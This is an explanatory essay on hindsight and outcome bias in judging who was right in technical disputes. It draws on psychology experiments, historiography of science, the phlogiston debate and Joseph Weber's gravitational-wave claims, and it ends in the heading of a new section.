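# Hindsight bias in judging who was right in technical disputes

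## What hindsight bias is, and four things "was right" can mean

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, in medical diagnosis, elections, court cases, business and sport. It is a particular hazard for anyone writing the history of a technical dispute, such as one over whether a design will hold, a method will work or a danger is real. The writer usually knows how the dispute ended, unlike the parties at the time, and this knowledge affects the writer's judgement of what they could have foreseen.

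Histories of disputes tend to conclude that one party was right. "Right" can mean at least four things, and hindsight bias affects some of them more than others. An invented case helps to distinguish them.

Two engineers, Marsh and Keller, review a valve before a pumping station begins a year-long trial. Marsh estimates a 20% chance that it will fail during the year, and Keller estimates 60%. The valve fails in the eighth month, and people at the station say Keller was right.

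They may mean that Keller's claim was true. Strictly speaking, neither man claimed the valve would fail, since both gave only a probability. But if the plant manager had insisted on a yes or no, Keller would have said yes and Marsh no, and the valve did fail.

Or they may mean that Keller had good grounds. Suppose the manufacturer had published service records for 200 valves of this design, 40 of which failed within a year. Marsh took his figure from those records. Keller had not read them; he had once fallen out with the supplier and thought poorly of everything it made. Whether someone had good grounds depends on the evidence at the time, meaning what they knew or could reasonably have found out when they made the claim. That evidence supported Marsh. The failure in month eight does not improve Keller's grounds, because it happened after he made his claim.

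A separate question is whether the probability was well judged, meaning that it fits how often such things happen. One failure is weak evidence about that, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The failure does favour Keller somewhat, because it was three times as probable on his figure as on Marsh's. Suppose that inspectors then open the other 30 valves from the same casting batch and find that 17 of them (57%) have cracks that would have ended in failure. Marsh's 20% is exact for all valves of this design, while Keller's 60% is close for the valves from this batch, although he reached it for a bad reason. Anyone who judges the two numbers therefore has to say which valves to count.

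Marsh and Keller can also be judged on their advice. A failure would cost the plant $1 million unless it had a spare ready, and a spare cost $50,000. Without a spare, the expected loss was $200,000 by Marsh's estimate and $600,000 by Keller's, so the plant should have bought one on either estimate. Marsh recommended buying it, while Keller advised against it even though he thought a failure was more likely than Marsh did.

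| Verdict | Marsh, who said 20% | Keller, who said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was true | No | Yes |
| The evidence at the time justified the claim | Yes | No |
| The probability was well judged | For the design, yes; for the batch, no | For the design, no; for the batch, yes |
| The action was sound | Yes | No |

If a history records only that "Keller was right", readers may credit him with being right in all four senses. They also can't tell which of those judgments are prone to hindsight bias. We need to know the outcome to judge whether a claim was true, but we have to set it aside to judge whether the grounds were good or the action sound, and people are bad at that.

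### Three forms of hindsight bias, and a neighbour

In *Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review of a field that then had more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"). After the valve fails, for example, Marsh may honestly but wrongly recall having said 35%. People may also come to see the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), as a reviewer might after seeing the cracks. Or they may come to believe that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"), as a colleague might even if he never gave a forecast.

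The three forms can occur separately. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) gives the example of a voter who remembers an election forecast perfectly but is still convinced that the result was inevitable. An outcome can also look inevitable without looking foreseeable, as when a crack that nobody could see made a failure certain. Each form distorts a different part of a writer's account of a dispute. Faulty memory affects the interviews and memoirs the writer relies on. A sense of inevitability affects the narrative, making the losing side's reasons look like excuses. A sense of foreseeability affects how the writer assigns blame.

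The parties' own interests also strengthen the bias in some cases and weaken it in others. Roese and Vohs describe some studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and others in which they showed more. One explanation they offer is that people who feel they were in control, as after a setback at work, tend to say they could not have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If that is correct, an engineer who approved a valve that failed and a colleague who only watched will give a historian accounts that err in opposite directions, and averaging the two will not correct the errors.

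It is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. Roese and Vohs describe a physician who misses a tumour on an early X-ray, and a second who, after seeing a later X-ray, testifies that the first should have seen it. Anyone treating the patient now should use the later X-ray, but it doesn't show what a competent reader could have found in the earlier one. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) note in *Hindsight Bias*, their overview of the field, that some psychologists even regard the bias itself as a natural by-product of learning.

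Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, list it among the many other names for hindsight bias, but note that some authors distinguish the two. The distinction is useful when judging who was right in a dispute, and the classic experiment shows why.

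Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran that experiment in 1988 with only 20 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. Their participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the patient decides to go ahead, and in another his physician does. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision on a seven-point scale from "incorrect and inexcusable" to "clearly correct".

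The decision and the facts available to the person making it are the same in every version, but participants rated the decision much higher when the patient lived. The difference was between 0.77 and 1.1 on Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Participants who said outcomes should not count in such a judgement also rated the decision higher when the patient lived, with a d of 0.64.

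Everyone who read the story was told the 8% figure, so outcome bias can operate even when the probabilities are undisputed and nobody misjudges them. In the valve case, it would lead a reviewer to condemn a decision to run without a spare if the valve failed and to overlook the same decision if it held. Hindsight bias would instead make the reviewer overestimate how probable the failure had looked. The two can work together, since a failure that seems obvious in retrospect makes the person who did not prepare for it look worse.

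### The British and the Gurkhas

Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and published them in a 1975 paper. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a journal's reprint of that paper. His best-known experimental material is a passage of about 150 words from a history of nineteenth-century Britain. It is about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal.

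The passage contains reasons to expect almost any outcome. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The older British commanders had gained their experience on the plains, where the enemy ran away from a determined attack. Their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Fischhoff offered four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

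He divided his students at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. Each of the others read it with an extra sentence that gave one of the four endings as what had really happened, so that three groups in five were reading a falsehood. (The British won.) All the students then had to say how probable each ending had been, in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students, about 20 to a group:

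| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, and tested two of the four events on a second group of students. That gave him 24 comparisons, and in all 24, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than students who were told none. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8. Being told that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was stronger for endings that had seemed less likely. For Marsh's valve, doubling the odds would turn a 20% chance into 33%.

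The shift was a matter of degree, and only 2.1% of the students who had learned of an ending called it certain. That may make the bias harder to catch, because a historian who thinks an outcome was likelier than it seemed at the time, but far from certain, sounds reasonable.

Four groups of students read the same passage and were told of four incompatible endings. Each group found its own ending more probable than uninformed readers did, so they cannot all have been learning the truth about the 1814 war. Fischhoff concedes that a reader can in principle learn something about Gurkhas from a report of a Gurkha victory. He also concedes that no one can say what the true probability of a single war's ending was, just as no one can refute a person who puts the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%.

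The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Fischhoff asked them to rate each statement in the passage for its relevance to the outcome, on a scale of one to seven. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the statement about officers who learned caution after sharp reverses scored 4.28 with no ending given, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha one. The statement describes an army learning its lesson, which seems more relevant to readers who know that the British won. This matters for historians, who have to choose which evidence to report before they weigh any of it. Fischhoff quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that his colleagues give prominence to the forces that won and push the rest into the background, a habit close to what others call Whig history.

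In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 new students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than uninformed students had. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. They also believed that they would have seen which facts mattered without being told the ending. Either they did not notice that knowing the ending had changed their judgement, or they noticed and could not undo it.

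The Gurkha passage produced the weakest results in this second experiment. Students whom Fischhoff had told of a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for uninformed students. For two of the other three endings, the informed students gave slightly lower probabilities than the uninformed ones. Fischhoff could see no reason for this other than sampling error. The passage, which textbooks often retell, illustrates the method well, but the evidence for the bias comes from all four events together.

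A third experiment came closest to what a historian does. Ninety-four students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had judged the same events. Guessers who knew an ending credited those students with more foresight than guessers who did not, in 14 of 16 comparisons and by an average of 8.7 points. They also gave more reasons for their answers. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened makes it easier to know where to look for reasons, so a well-argued retrospective account may not be a sign of sound judgement.

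### Nixon's journeys of 1972

The students in those experiments had made no forecasts before they learned the outcomes, so Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected forecasts of real events before they happened. Early in 1972, shortly before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao, visiting Lenin's tomb or declaring the trips a success. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates and to say which of the events had taken place.

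When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and when they believed it had not happened, a lower one. Bernstein and colleagues report that people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled having thought it likely.

People's original forecasts were overconfident, and too many of the events they had called very unlikely or impossible happened. In the forecasts as they remembered them, almost nothing they had called unlikely had happened. They had forgotten the errors that might have taught them to be more careful. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, describes a similar long-run danger, which is that people will be surprised often in the future if the past seems to hold no surprises.

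### How well the finding has held up

These were small groups of students in one country, and psychologists have had to give up a number of well-known results from that period. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan, Gilad Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment of Fischhoff (1975), in which people try to ignore what they know. With 890 participants, they found a mean effect of d = 0.60. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer from people who know the ending is higher than about 73% of the answers from people who do not. The same team repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) on how people regard the results of scientific studies once they have seen them, and found an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants.

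In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, a Brazilian team (Seda and colleagues, 2025) ran the same second experiment on 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew an ending and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, they found a very small effect in the expected direction (d = 0.12). They conclude that the original study replicates poorly.

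Chance alone can't easily explain the difference between 0.60 and 0.12. One failure in a smaller sample is not enough to overturn a finding that researchers have reproduced in many settings, but it is a reason not to treat any single number as the size of the bias. The size seems to depend a good deal on the material. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Yopchick and Kim, who invented a battle between two peoples and told readers who won, along with one other fact. When the fact helped to explain the victory (the winners had better discipline), readers thought an uninformed person would have seen it coming. When the fact was irrelevant, they showed no bias. When the fact favored the losing side (the losers had better discipline), the bias reversed, and readers thought an uninformed person would have expected the other result.

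Knowledge of an outcome, then, biases judgment most when it comes with a good causal explanation. Technical disputes almost always have one. After a valve fails, for example, someone takes it apart, finds the crack and writes an accurate report. The effect in such disputes is therefore probably nearer the upper figure than the lower, though neither replication used anything like an engineering inquiry.

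Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, disagree about whether expertise protects against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found in 1991 that experts showed less of the bias, and that Rebecca Guilbault and her colleagues found no relation in 2004. The later analysis is more credible because it covered more studies and defined experts more tightly. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on historical judgement for the US Department of Defense, Fischhoff had similarly said that professional as well as lay students of the past second-guess historical actors unfairly. An engineer judging other engineers will understand the valve better than an outsider would, but may not be exempt from the bias.

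### Before and after in Wikipedia

All of this evidence comes from questionnaires. But someone writing a history has time, sources, colleagues and often an editor, any of which might remove the bias. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of every article, so researchers can test this by comparing what its authors wrote before an event with what they wrote after it.

Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2018) made that comparison for a range of events in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*. According to von der Beck, who did her doctorate on the subject, they found hindsight distortions only in the few articles on disasters. The information in the later versions of those articles was selected and presented in a way that suggested the event had been likely and foreseeable, which the earlier versions did not suggest.

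People want explanations for disasters more than for any other events, which fits the idea that a causal story drives the bias. Von der Beck's example is the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. The public knew almost at once that an earthquake and a tsunami had caused it. People learned of further causes only later, such as how unprepared the plant's staff had been, and most of them learned this from media meant to explain why the accident had happened.

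Wikipedia requires authors to rely on verifiable sources and keep a neutral point of view, which ought to limit hindsight bias. Von der Beck explains how the bias can persist even when authors follow both rules. Authors searching for causes favour facts that lead to the known outcome, so they may write a sober article in which every sentence is true and well sourced, but all the sources support the same conclusion. A fact-checker would pass such an article. Working in groups doesn't reliably remove the bias, since the authors are likely to share it, and earlier studies found it at least as strong in groups as in individuals.

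The comparison is imperfect because an article written after an accident should contain more about its causes, which investigators have since found. It takes judgement to tell a legitimate addition from one that makes the outcome look foreseeable. Too few articles were affected to support a sweeping claim about historical writing. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (2019), a later paper by the same group, suggests that sources and rules reduce the bias people would show unaided. The risk seems to be concentrated in accounts of failures and catastrophes, where a verdict on who was right matters most.

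In her experiments, von der Beck found that more biased writers produced more biased texts, and that reading a biased article could increase the reader's bias. A historian who begins with the standard accounts of a dispute may therefore absorb that bias before consulting any archival sources.

In two studies in her thesis, von der Beck also found that a plausible conjecture was enough to produce hindsight bias, at about the same strength as definite knowledge. Psychologists had generally assumed that the bias requires a known outcome. Von der Beck wondered about cases such as flight MH370, which vanished from radar in March 2014 and left the public to guess at what had happened. If her finding holds up, a writer who feels sure how an unresolved dispute will end may already be reading the early evidence as if it had pointed there all along.

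## Deciding whether a historian should give a verdict at all

The surest way for a historian to avoid a verdict biased by hindsight is to give no verdict. Some historians and sociologists of science recommend this, though for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Scientists who write history usually reject it. The two groups are often answering different questions, and separating those questions resolves much of their disagreement, but not all of it.

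### Butterfield and the Whigs

The Whigs were the English party that sided with Parliament against the Crown in the late seventeenth century. Historians who sympathised with them told English history as a long advance from the Protestant Reformation to modern liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) made "Whig history" a name for the fault of sorting past people by whether they helped or hindered what is now accepted. He thought any historian could make this mistake, whatever their politics. Jardine (2003) notes that mainstream historians resisted applying the label so broadly, as did Butterfield himself in later work.

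His argument starts from the fact that no historian can report everything that happened in the sixteenth century. A historian who keeps whatever matters "from our point of view" will keep the people and sayings that resemble modern ones, so the past will seem to lead straight to the present. The historian then mistakes this result of selection for a discovery about causes. Further research can't correct the mistake while the historian keeps selecting material in the same way.

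Martin Luther is the main example. Whig historians credited his revolt against the Pope with bringing about religious liberty. Butterfield replies that Luther wanted a society under the discipline of the Bible, and that he may have objected more to the Popes' laxity than to their severity. The revolt helped bring on a century of religious wars, and toleration came out of those wars, partly through rulers such as Elizabeth I of England and Catherine de' Medici in France, who put public order ahead of doctrine. The modern secular state is no closer to what Luther wanted than to what the Popes wanted. Butterfield concludes that we can never say the course of events has proved Luther, or anyone else, right "in the long run".

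That conclusion depends on the kind of dispute Butterfield had in mind. Luther and the Pope disagreed about how people ought to live, which no later event can settle. Butterfield's rule is against judgements of value, and he doesn't discuss disputes like the one over the valve, in which both parties would have accepted the same event as the answer. He even allows that some reference to the present may be inescapable.

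His point about selection applies to technical disputes, as it does to Wikipedia's articles on disasters. For every memo that warned about the valve that failed, the plant's files may hold another that warned about a part that never broke.

### Explaining a belief without using its truth

The other main objection to verdicts came from sociology. In the 1970s David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, set out what he called the Strong Programme, a plan for explaining scientific beliefs by their causes. Its best-known rule is the symmetry principle, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes from Bloor's 1976 book: "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".

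Bloor objected to a habit that Shahryari (2021) describes in *A Tension in the Strong Program*. Historians and philosophers tended to explain true beliefs by the reasons for them, and false ones by factors such as money, politics, religion or national pride. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this a method. He reconstructed as much of the history of science as he could as a series of rational steps, and left the rest to psychology and sociology. Bloor complained that a historian using such a method first decides who was right and then finds causes to match. The account would be much the same whatever had actually led the people involved to their beliefs.

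In the dispute between the engineers Marsh and Keller about the valve, a historian with this habit would assume that Keller, who thought a failure likely, had noticed something about the valve, and would look for complacency or pressure from management behind Marsh's lower figure. A historian who asked both men what they had read, whom they trusted and what they stood to lose would have found that Marsh's figure came from service records and Keller's from a grudge.

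In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor says that symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs. He rejects the claim, often made by critics, that it means all beliefs are equally good, and points out that the principle makes sense only if beliefs divide into true and false. He also calls it indefensible to read the Strong Programme as saying that evidence does not influence scientists.

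Bloor held that reasons are themselves social, because what counts as evidence depends on assumptions and training that a community shares. Shahryari argues that if so, an account that explains true beliefs by reasons and false ones by social interests uses only one kind of cause, and Bloor has no ground for objecting to it. A historian of disputes doesn't need to settle this argument, because the useful part of symmetry is the rule against letting the outcome decide where to look for causes, and that rule holds whether or not reasons are social.

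The French sociologist Bruno Latour made the ban stricter. One of his rules of method in *Science in Action* (1987) forbids using nature to explain how a controversy was settled, because people agree on a picture of nature only by settling the controversy. Gieryn's review of the book, *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, describes Latour's drawings of Janus, the Roman god with two faces. The old face says that nature was the cause that allowed people to settle their controversies, and the young one says that nature "will be the consequence of settlement".

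Latour's rule would exclude a sentence such as "Physicists agreed that the instrument had detected nothing because there was nothing to detect". While they were arguing, the physicists could consult nature only through the instruments and arguments in dispute. According to the philosopher Kuukkanen, Latour accepts that there is a reality and denies only that anyone has independent access to it. Kuukkanen doubts, though, that Latour can explain on this view why some science succeeds and some fails.

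Symmetry and Latour's rule are both rules about how to explain beliefs. A historian can follow both and still ask whether a belief was true. For example, a historian can say that the valve failed, as Keller expected, without using the failure to explain why Keller expected it. The failure would be a bad explanation, since it came eight months later.

The crack may already have been there, and it could have influenced Keller if he had heard the valve rattle. But then the rattle, which was part of the evidence at the time, explains his belief. This suggests a milder version of Latour's rule that a historian can accept: a fact about nature may help explain a belief only through the way it reached the believer.

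### Judging past science by present knowledge

The physicist Steven Weinberg answered Butterfield in a 2015 essay for The New York Review of Books. He concedes that talk of right and wrong has no place in the history of art or fashion, and he thinks the same is probably true of religion. But in the history of science, he says, we can tell who was right. Time has shown that Copernicus was right about the solar system against the followers of Ptolemy, and Newton against the followers of Descartes.

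Weinberg wants to trace how people learned to learn about the world, which requires some knowledge of which methods worked. He has little interest in scoring people on whether they got the facts right. Democritus was right when he proposed, around 400 BC, that matter consists of atoms, but no surviving fragment of his writing mentions an observation that could suggest atoms, and nobody in the ancient world could have tested the idea. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but he was right to demand that a theory match the measurements. Weinberg would judge such ideas and practices by present standards, but not the individuals.

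The historian David Lindberg called it unfair and pointless to judge Aristotle by how far he anticipated modern science, as though he had been trying to answer our questions. Weinberg calls this nonsense, arguing that the point of science is to understand the world, whatever questions are popular at the time. They are partly addressing different questions, since Lindberg wants to know how well Aristotle did what he set out to do, and Weinberg wants to know how far it advanced our understanding. Both questions are fair, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the other.

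One of Weinberg's examples also shows that knowing who was right tells a historian little about who had good reasons at the time. He points out that the simplest versions of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories predict exactly the same apparent motions of the sun, moon and planets. Astronomers who compared those predictions in 1550 would have found no reason in them to favour Copernicus, although he was right.

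Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, thinks that the usual defence of Whig history, that science makes progress and politics may not, does not answer Butterfield. Butterfield never denied that some things had improved, but he argued that saying so adds nothing to our understanding of the past.

Bouterse defends present-day concepts on other grounds, arguing that historians have to start from the concepts they have and can correct them against the sources. A historian may begin reading seventeenth-century texts expecting scientists and magicians to be different people, find that they often weren't, and drop the distinction. Bouterse does rule out saying that something happened which could not have happened at the time. A historian may mention electrons in an account of experiments done before anyone had discovered them, but can't describe the experimenters as reasoning about them.

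Historians would find a complete ban on present knowledge hard to obey. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, told historians to set aside the science they know as far as possible. Bouterse points out that Kuhn, in the same paragraph, also told them to pay special attention to their subject's apparent errors, which nobody can spot without that science. Presentism, the use of present knowledge, concepts or concerns to select, describe or judge the past, covers too many practices to accept or reject as a whole. Armitage (2020), in *In Defense of Presentism*, counts at least five ways historians use the word, from the belief that the past was heading towards the present to a preference for recent periods.

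Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, also thinks presentism is unavoidable, because historians write for present-day readers and have their own purposes. But unlike the Whig historians Butterfield criticized, he uses present knowledge to reexamine disputes that the winners had treated as settled.

### Did chemists drop phlogiston too early?

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and gave off when they burned. In their view, a metal also lost phlogiston when it burned or rusted to a powder, called a calx, and regained it when the calx was smelted with charcoal. In the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier argued that the burning substance instead takes up oxygen from the air, which is why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. By the end of the century most chemists agreed with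 him.

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. He thinks chemistry would have done better to keep using both the phlogiston system and Lavoisier's, not that Lavoisier should have lost.

Part of Chang's case is that Lavoisier also does poorly by modern standards. Lavoisier thought all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. He thought heat was a weightless fluid and listed it among the elements. In Chang's view, historians who declare him the winner on the basis of modern chemistry are mostly repeating what his own side said at the time.

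The weight that metals gain when they turn to calx did not refute phlogiston as decisively as textbooks suggest. In 1784, Henry Cavendish proposed that the metal gives up phlogiston and takes on water, which supplies the extra weight.

Phlogiston theory also explained why metals are shiny and malleable and resemble one another far more than their ores do: they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier considered metals elements and had no explanation for their likeness. Chemists now say that metals all have loosely bound electrons, and that a metal gives up electrons when it oxidises, so something does leave the metal, as phlogiston theory held. Chang suggests that chemists might have reached the ideas of chemical energy and the electron sooner if they had kept phlogiston.

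The main reply came from the philosopher Martin Kusch, in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015). Kusch argues that chemists at the time had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier's views, and that Chang has reduced a many-sided debate to a contest between two systems. The second criticism supports the first, because defenders of phlogiston did not agree on what it was. Only some identified it with hydrogen gas, and they revised their accounts as new experiments came in. Richard Kirwan, who defended phlogiston in a book in 1787, gave it up within a few years.

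Chang's comparison with electrons is suggestive, but it can't count in favour of anyone who defended phlogiston in 1790, because nobody then could have known about electrons. Their position was a little like that of Democritus on atoms. The claim that chemistry would have moved faster with two systems is very hard to test, because it is about a history that never happened.

Chang's argument is stronger about what chemistry lost. For a long time, chemists stopped asking why metals are alike. It was a good question, and we need present knowledge to see how good. Whether they were right to drop phlogiston depends on the reasons available to them at the time, and Kusch seems to have the stronger argument on that point.

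### Weber's bars

The dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves is a harder test. Sociologists and philosophers have argued about it for decades, and physicists have since detected the waves he was looking for.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that violent movements of mass send out waves that slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a ton, hung in a vacuum and fitted with sensors. A wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles a second, should make the cylinder vibrate.

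Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber set up another bar near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when the signals from both jumped at once. He estimated how many coincidences would occur by chance by shifting one record in time and counting again. He found more coincidences in the unshifted records than in the shifted ones. In 1969 he announced that he had evidence of gravitational waves.

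The waves would have had to be extremely strong. Weber soon reported that they seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. If they did, and if the accepted theory of how his bars responded was right, the galaxy was losing mass too fast to have lasted as long as it has. Several groups still took him seriously enough to build bars of their own. None could confirm his result, and by about 1975 most physicists had stopped believing it.

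The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing these physicists in 1972, while the dispute was still going on. His early interviews have an advantage over memoirs because the physicists did not yet know how it would end. The interviews led him to what he calls the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether the waves exist, and the test of a good detector is whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether the waves exist.

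Collins writes, in a passage reproduced in University of Pittsburgh course notes, that it "can never be clear" whether a second experiment was done well enough to check the first. Most experimenters avoid this problem because they know what a working apparatus should do. For example, they know that a laser that won't burn anything isn't working. Nobody knew what a working gravitational-wave detector should do, so when a rival's bar detector found nothing, Weber could blame that detector.

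According to the same notes, the physicists told Collins that they judged one another partly on non-scientific grounds, such as faith in a colleague's ability and honesty. Collins says in *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981) that most of the negative results were ambiguous on their own, since each could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, was the first to publish a flat rejection, which seems to have encouraged others to do the same. The dispute never ended for Weber and his supporters.

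Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, answered in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) and elsewhere that the critics had good reasons of the ordinary scientific kind, including calibration. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Franklin holds that physicists can use calibration to validate their results independently of how they interpret them, while Collins holds that calibration alone isn't enough.

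In Weber's case, the critics fed pulses of known size into their bars, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, which his method suited better. His objection has some force, because an artificial pulse is a fair test only if it resembles a real signal. But the critics also ran their own data through Weber's method and still found nothing.

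Two mistakes in Weber's own work did him more damage. David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, found a programming error that had created nearly all the coincidences in one stretch of Weber's data. Weber had also reported coincidences between his bar and Douglass's, but it then emerged that the two groups had labelled their recordings by different clocks. Weber had been comparing data taken about four hours apart, so no wave could have caused those coincidences.

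The mix-up over the clocks is strong evidence against the regress, at least in its most sweeping form. Nobody has to know whether gravitational waves exist to see that recordings made four hours apart should not agree. If Weber's method found agreement between them, it could also find agreement where there was no real signal. The critics therefore had grounds for rejecting his evidence that did not depend on trusting their own detectors. The regress still partly applies to the critics' null results, since any one of them, taken alone, might have reflected a lack of skill.

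Collins and Franklin differ partly because they asked different questions. Collins asked how the argument ended, and Franklin asked whether the critics had good reason to reject Weber's claim, so both could be right. On his Cardiff University page, Collins says Franklin seems to read him as arguing that the critics were irrational and that replication was impossible. Collins says he argues neither.

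Franklin and Collins still disagree about what persuaded the physicists. Franklin relied mainly on published papers, where scientists give the reasons they expect colleagues to respect, while Collins relied heavily on interviews, where they also give other reasons. *Conflicting expert testimony and the search for gravitational waves* (2009) looks for common ground, suggesting that the experimental evidence may not have been enough to settle the dispute, but that physicists also had sound reasons to trust some colleagues more than others. This seems right. Someone who learned of the programming error had good reason to be warier of Weber's other results, and that wariness is both a judgement about a person and a response to evidence.

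### What the LIGO detection changes

On 14 September 2015 LIGO, a pair of American detectors that use lasers to compare the lengths of four-kilometre tunnels, recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. Weber had died in 2000. The detection may seem to prove him right.

LIGO's detection proved that gravitational waves exist, which Weber's critics had not denied. Most of them expected the waves to exist because general relativity predicts them. They denied that Weber's bars had registered any, and LIGO's result, if it bears on that question at all, counts against him. The wave LIGO detected stretched space by about one part in 10²¹, perhaps 100,000 times too little for his bars to detect. Its frequency rose from about 35 to 250 cycles a second, far below the 1,660 at which the bars resonated. A stronger source might in principle have been active in 1969 and gone quiet since,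 but given the programming error and the mismatched clocks, there is little reason to think so.

A discovery in 2015 can change the verdict on Weber's claim without changing the verdict on his critics' reasoning. If LIGO had found a stream of powerful waves from the centre of the galaxy, Weber's claim might have been true, and historians would have to ask why the other bars had missed the waves. But the programming error would still have been an error, and the critics' grounds in 1975 would have been just as good.

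Knowing the outcome does help explain the excess of coincidences in Weber's records, though Latour's rule, read strictly, would forbid that explanation. Strong waves passing through the bars would be the obvious cause, but there almost certainly weren't any, so a historian has to look at the noise, the computer programs and the settings. Garwin suspected that Weber had adjusted his analysis until it gave the strongest result. But present knowledge can't explain why a physicist in 1970 believed Weber or doubted him.

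Collins kept studying the field and accepted the LIGO detection, which he wrote about in *Gravity's Kiss* (2017). Evidently a sociologist can explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause and still believe that some are true.

### A working rule

It is best to begin with the questions that a historian answers worse for knowing the outcome.

| Question, in order | Use the outcome? | In Weber's case |
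|---|---|---|
| What did each party claim? | No | Weber claimed that his bars had registered waves. His critics accepted the waves but not the detections. |
| Why did each party believe it? | No | On both sides, from readings, theory and trust in particular people. |
| Did the evidence at the time justify the claim? | No | It made Weber's claim worth checking at first. Once his mistakes were public, it favoured his critics. |
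| Was the claim true? | Yes | The waves exist, but his bars almost certainly did not detect them. |
| What produced the misleading evidence? | Yes | A programming error in one stretch of data, and probably noise and the choice of settings elsewhere. |
| Did the losing side have something worth keeping? | Yes | Comparing detectors far apart, which LIGO also does. |

A historian who answers the fourth question first will tend to answer the second and third to match. Taking the questions in order produces an account of the grounds that readers can check, so they can object if any of the first three answers relies on something nobody knew until later. It doesn't remove the bias, since Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome even when he asked them to.

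While answering the fifth question, the historian sometimes finds a clue that was in plain view during the dispute but that they missed on the first reading. They may then go back and count it towards the third question, provided that they can point to a document from the time in which it appears.

For some disputes, the historian can't answer the fourth question. If the parties disagreed about values, as Luther and the Pope did, later events can't answer it either, and a historian who takes sides has to say whose values they are judging by. If the parties disagreed about facts that nobody has yet established, the historian can still say whose claim the evidence supported, but not whose claim was true.

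## Establishing what each side claimed and whether the dispute is over

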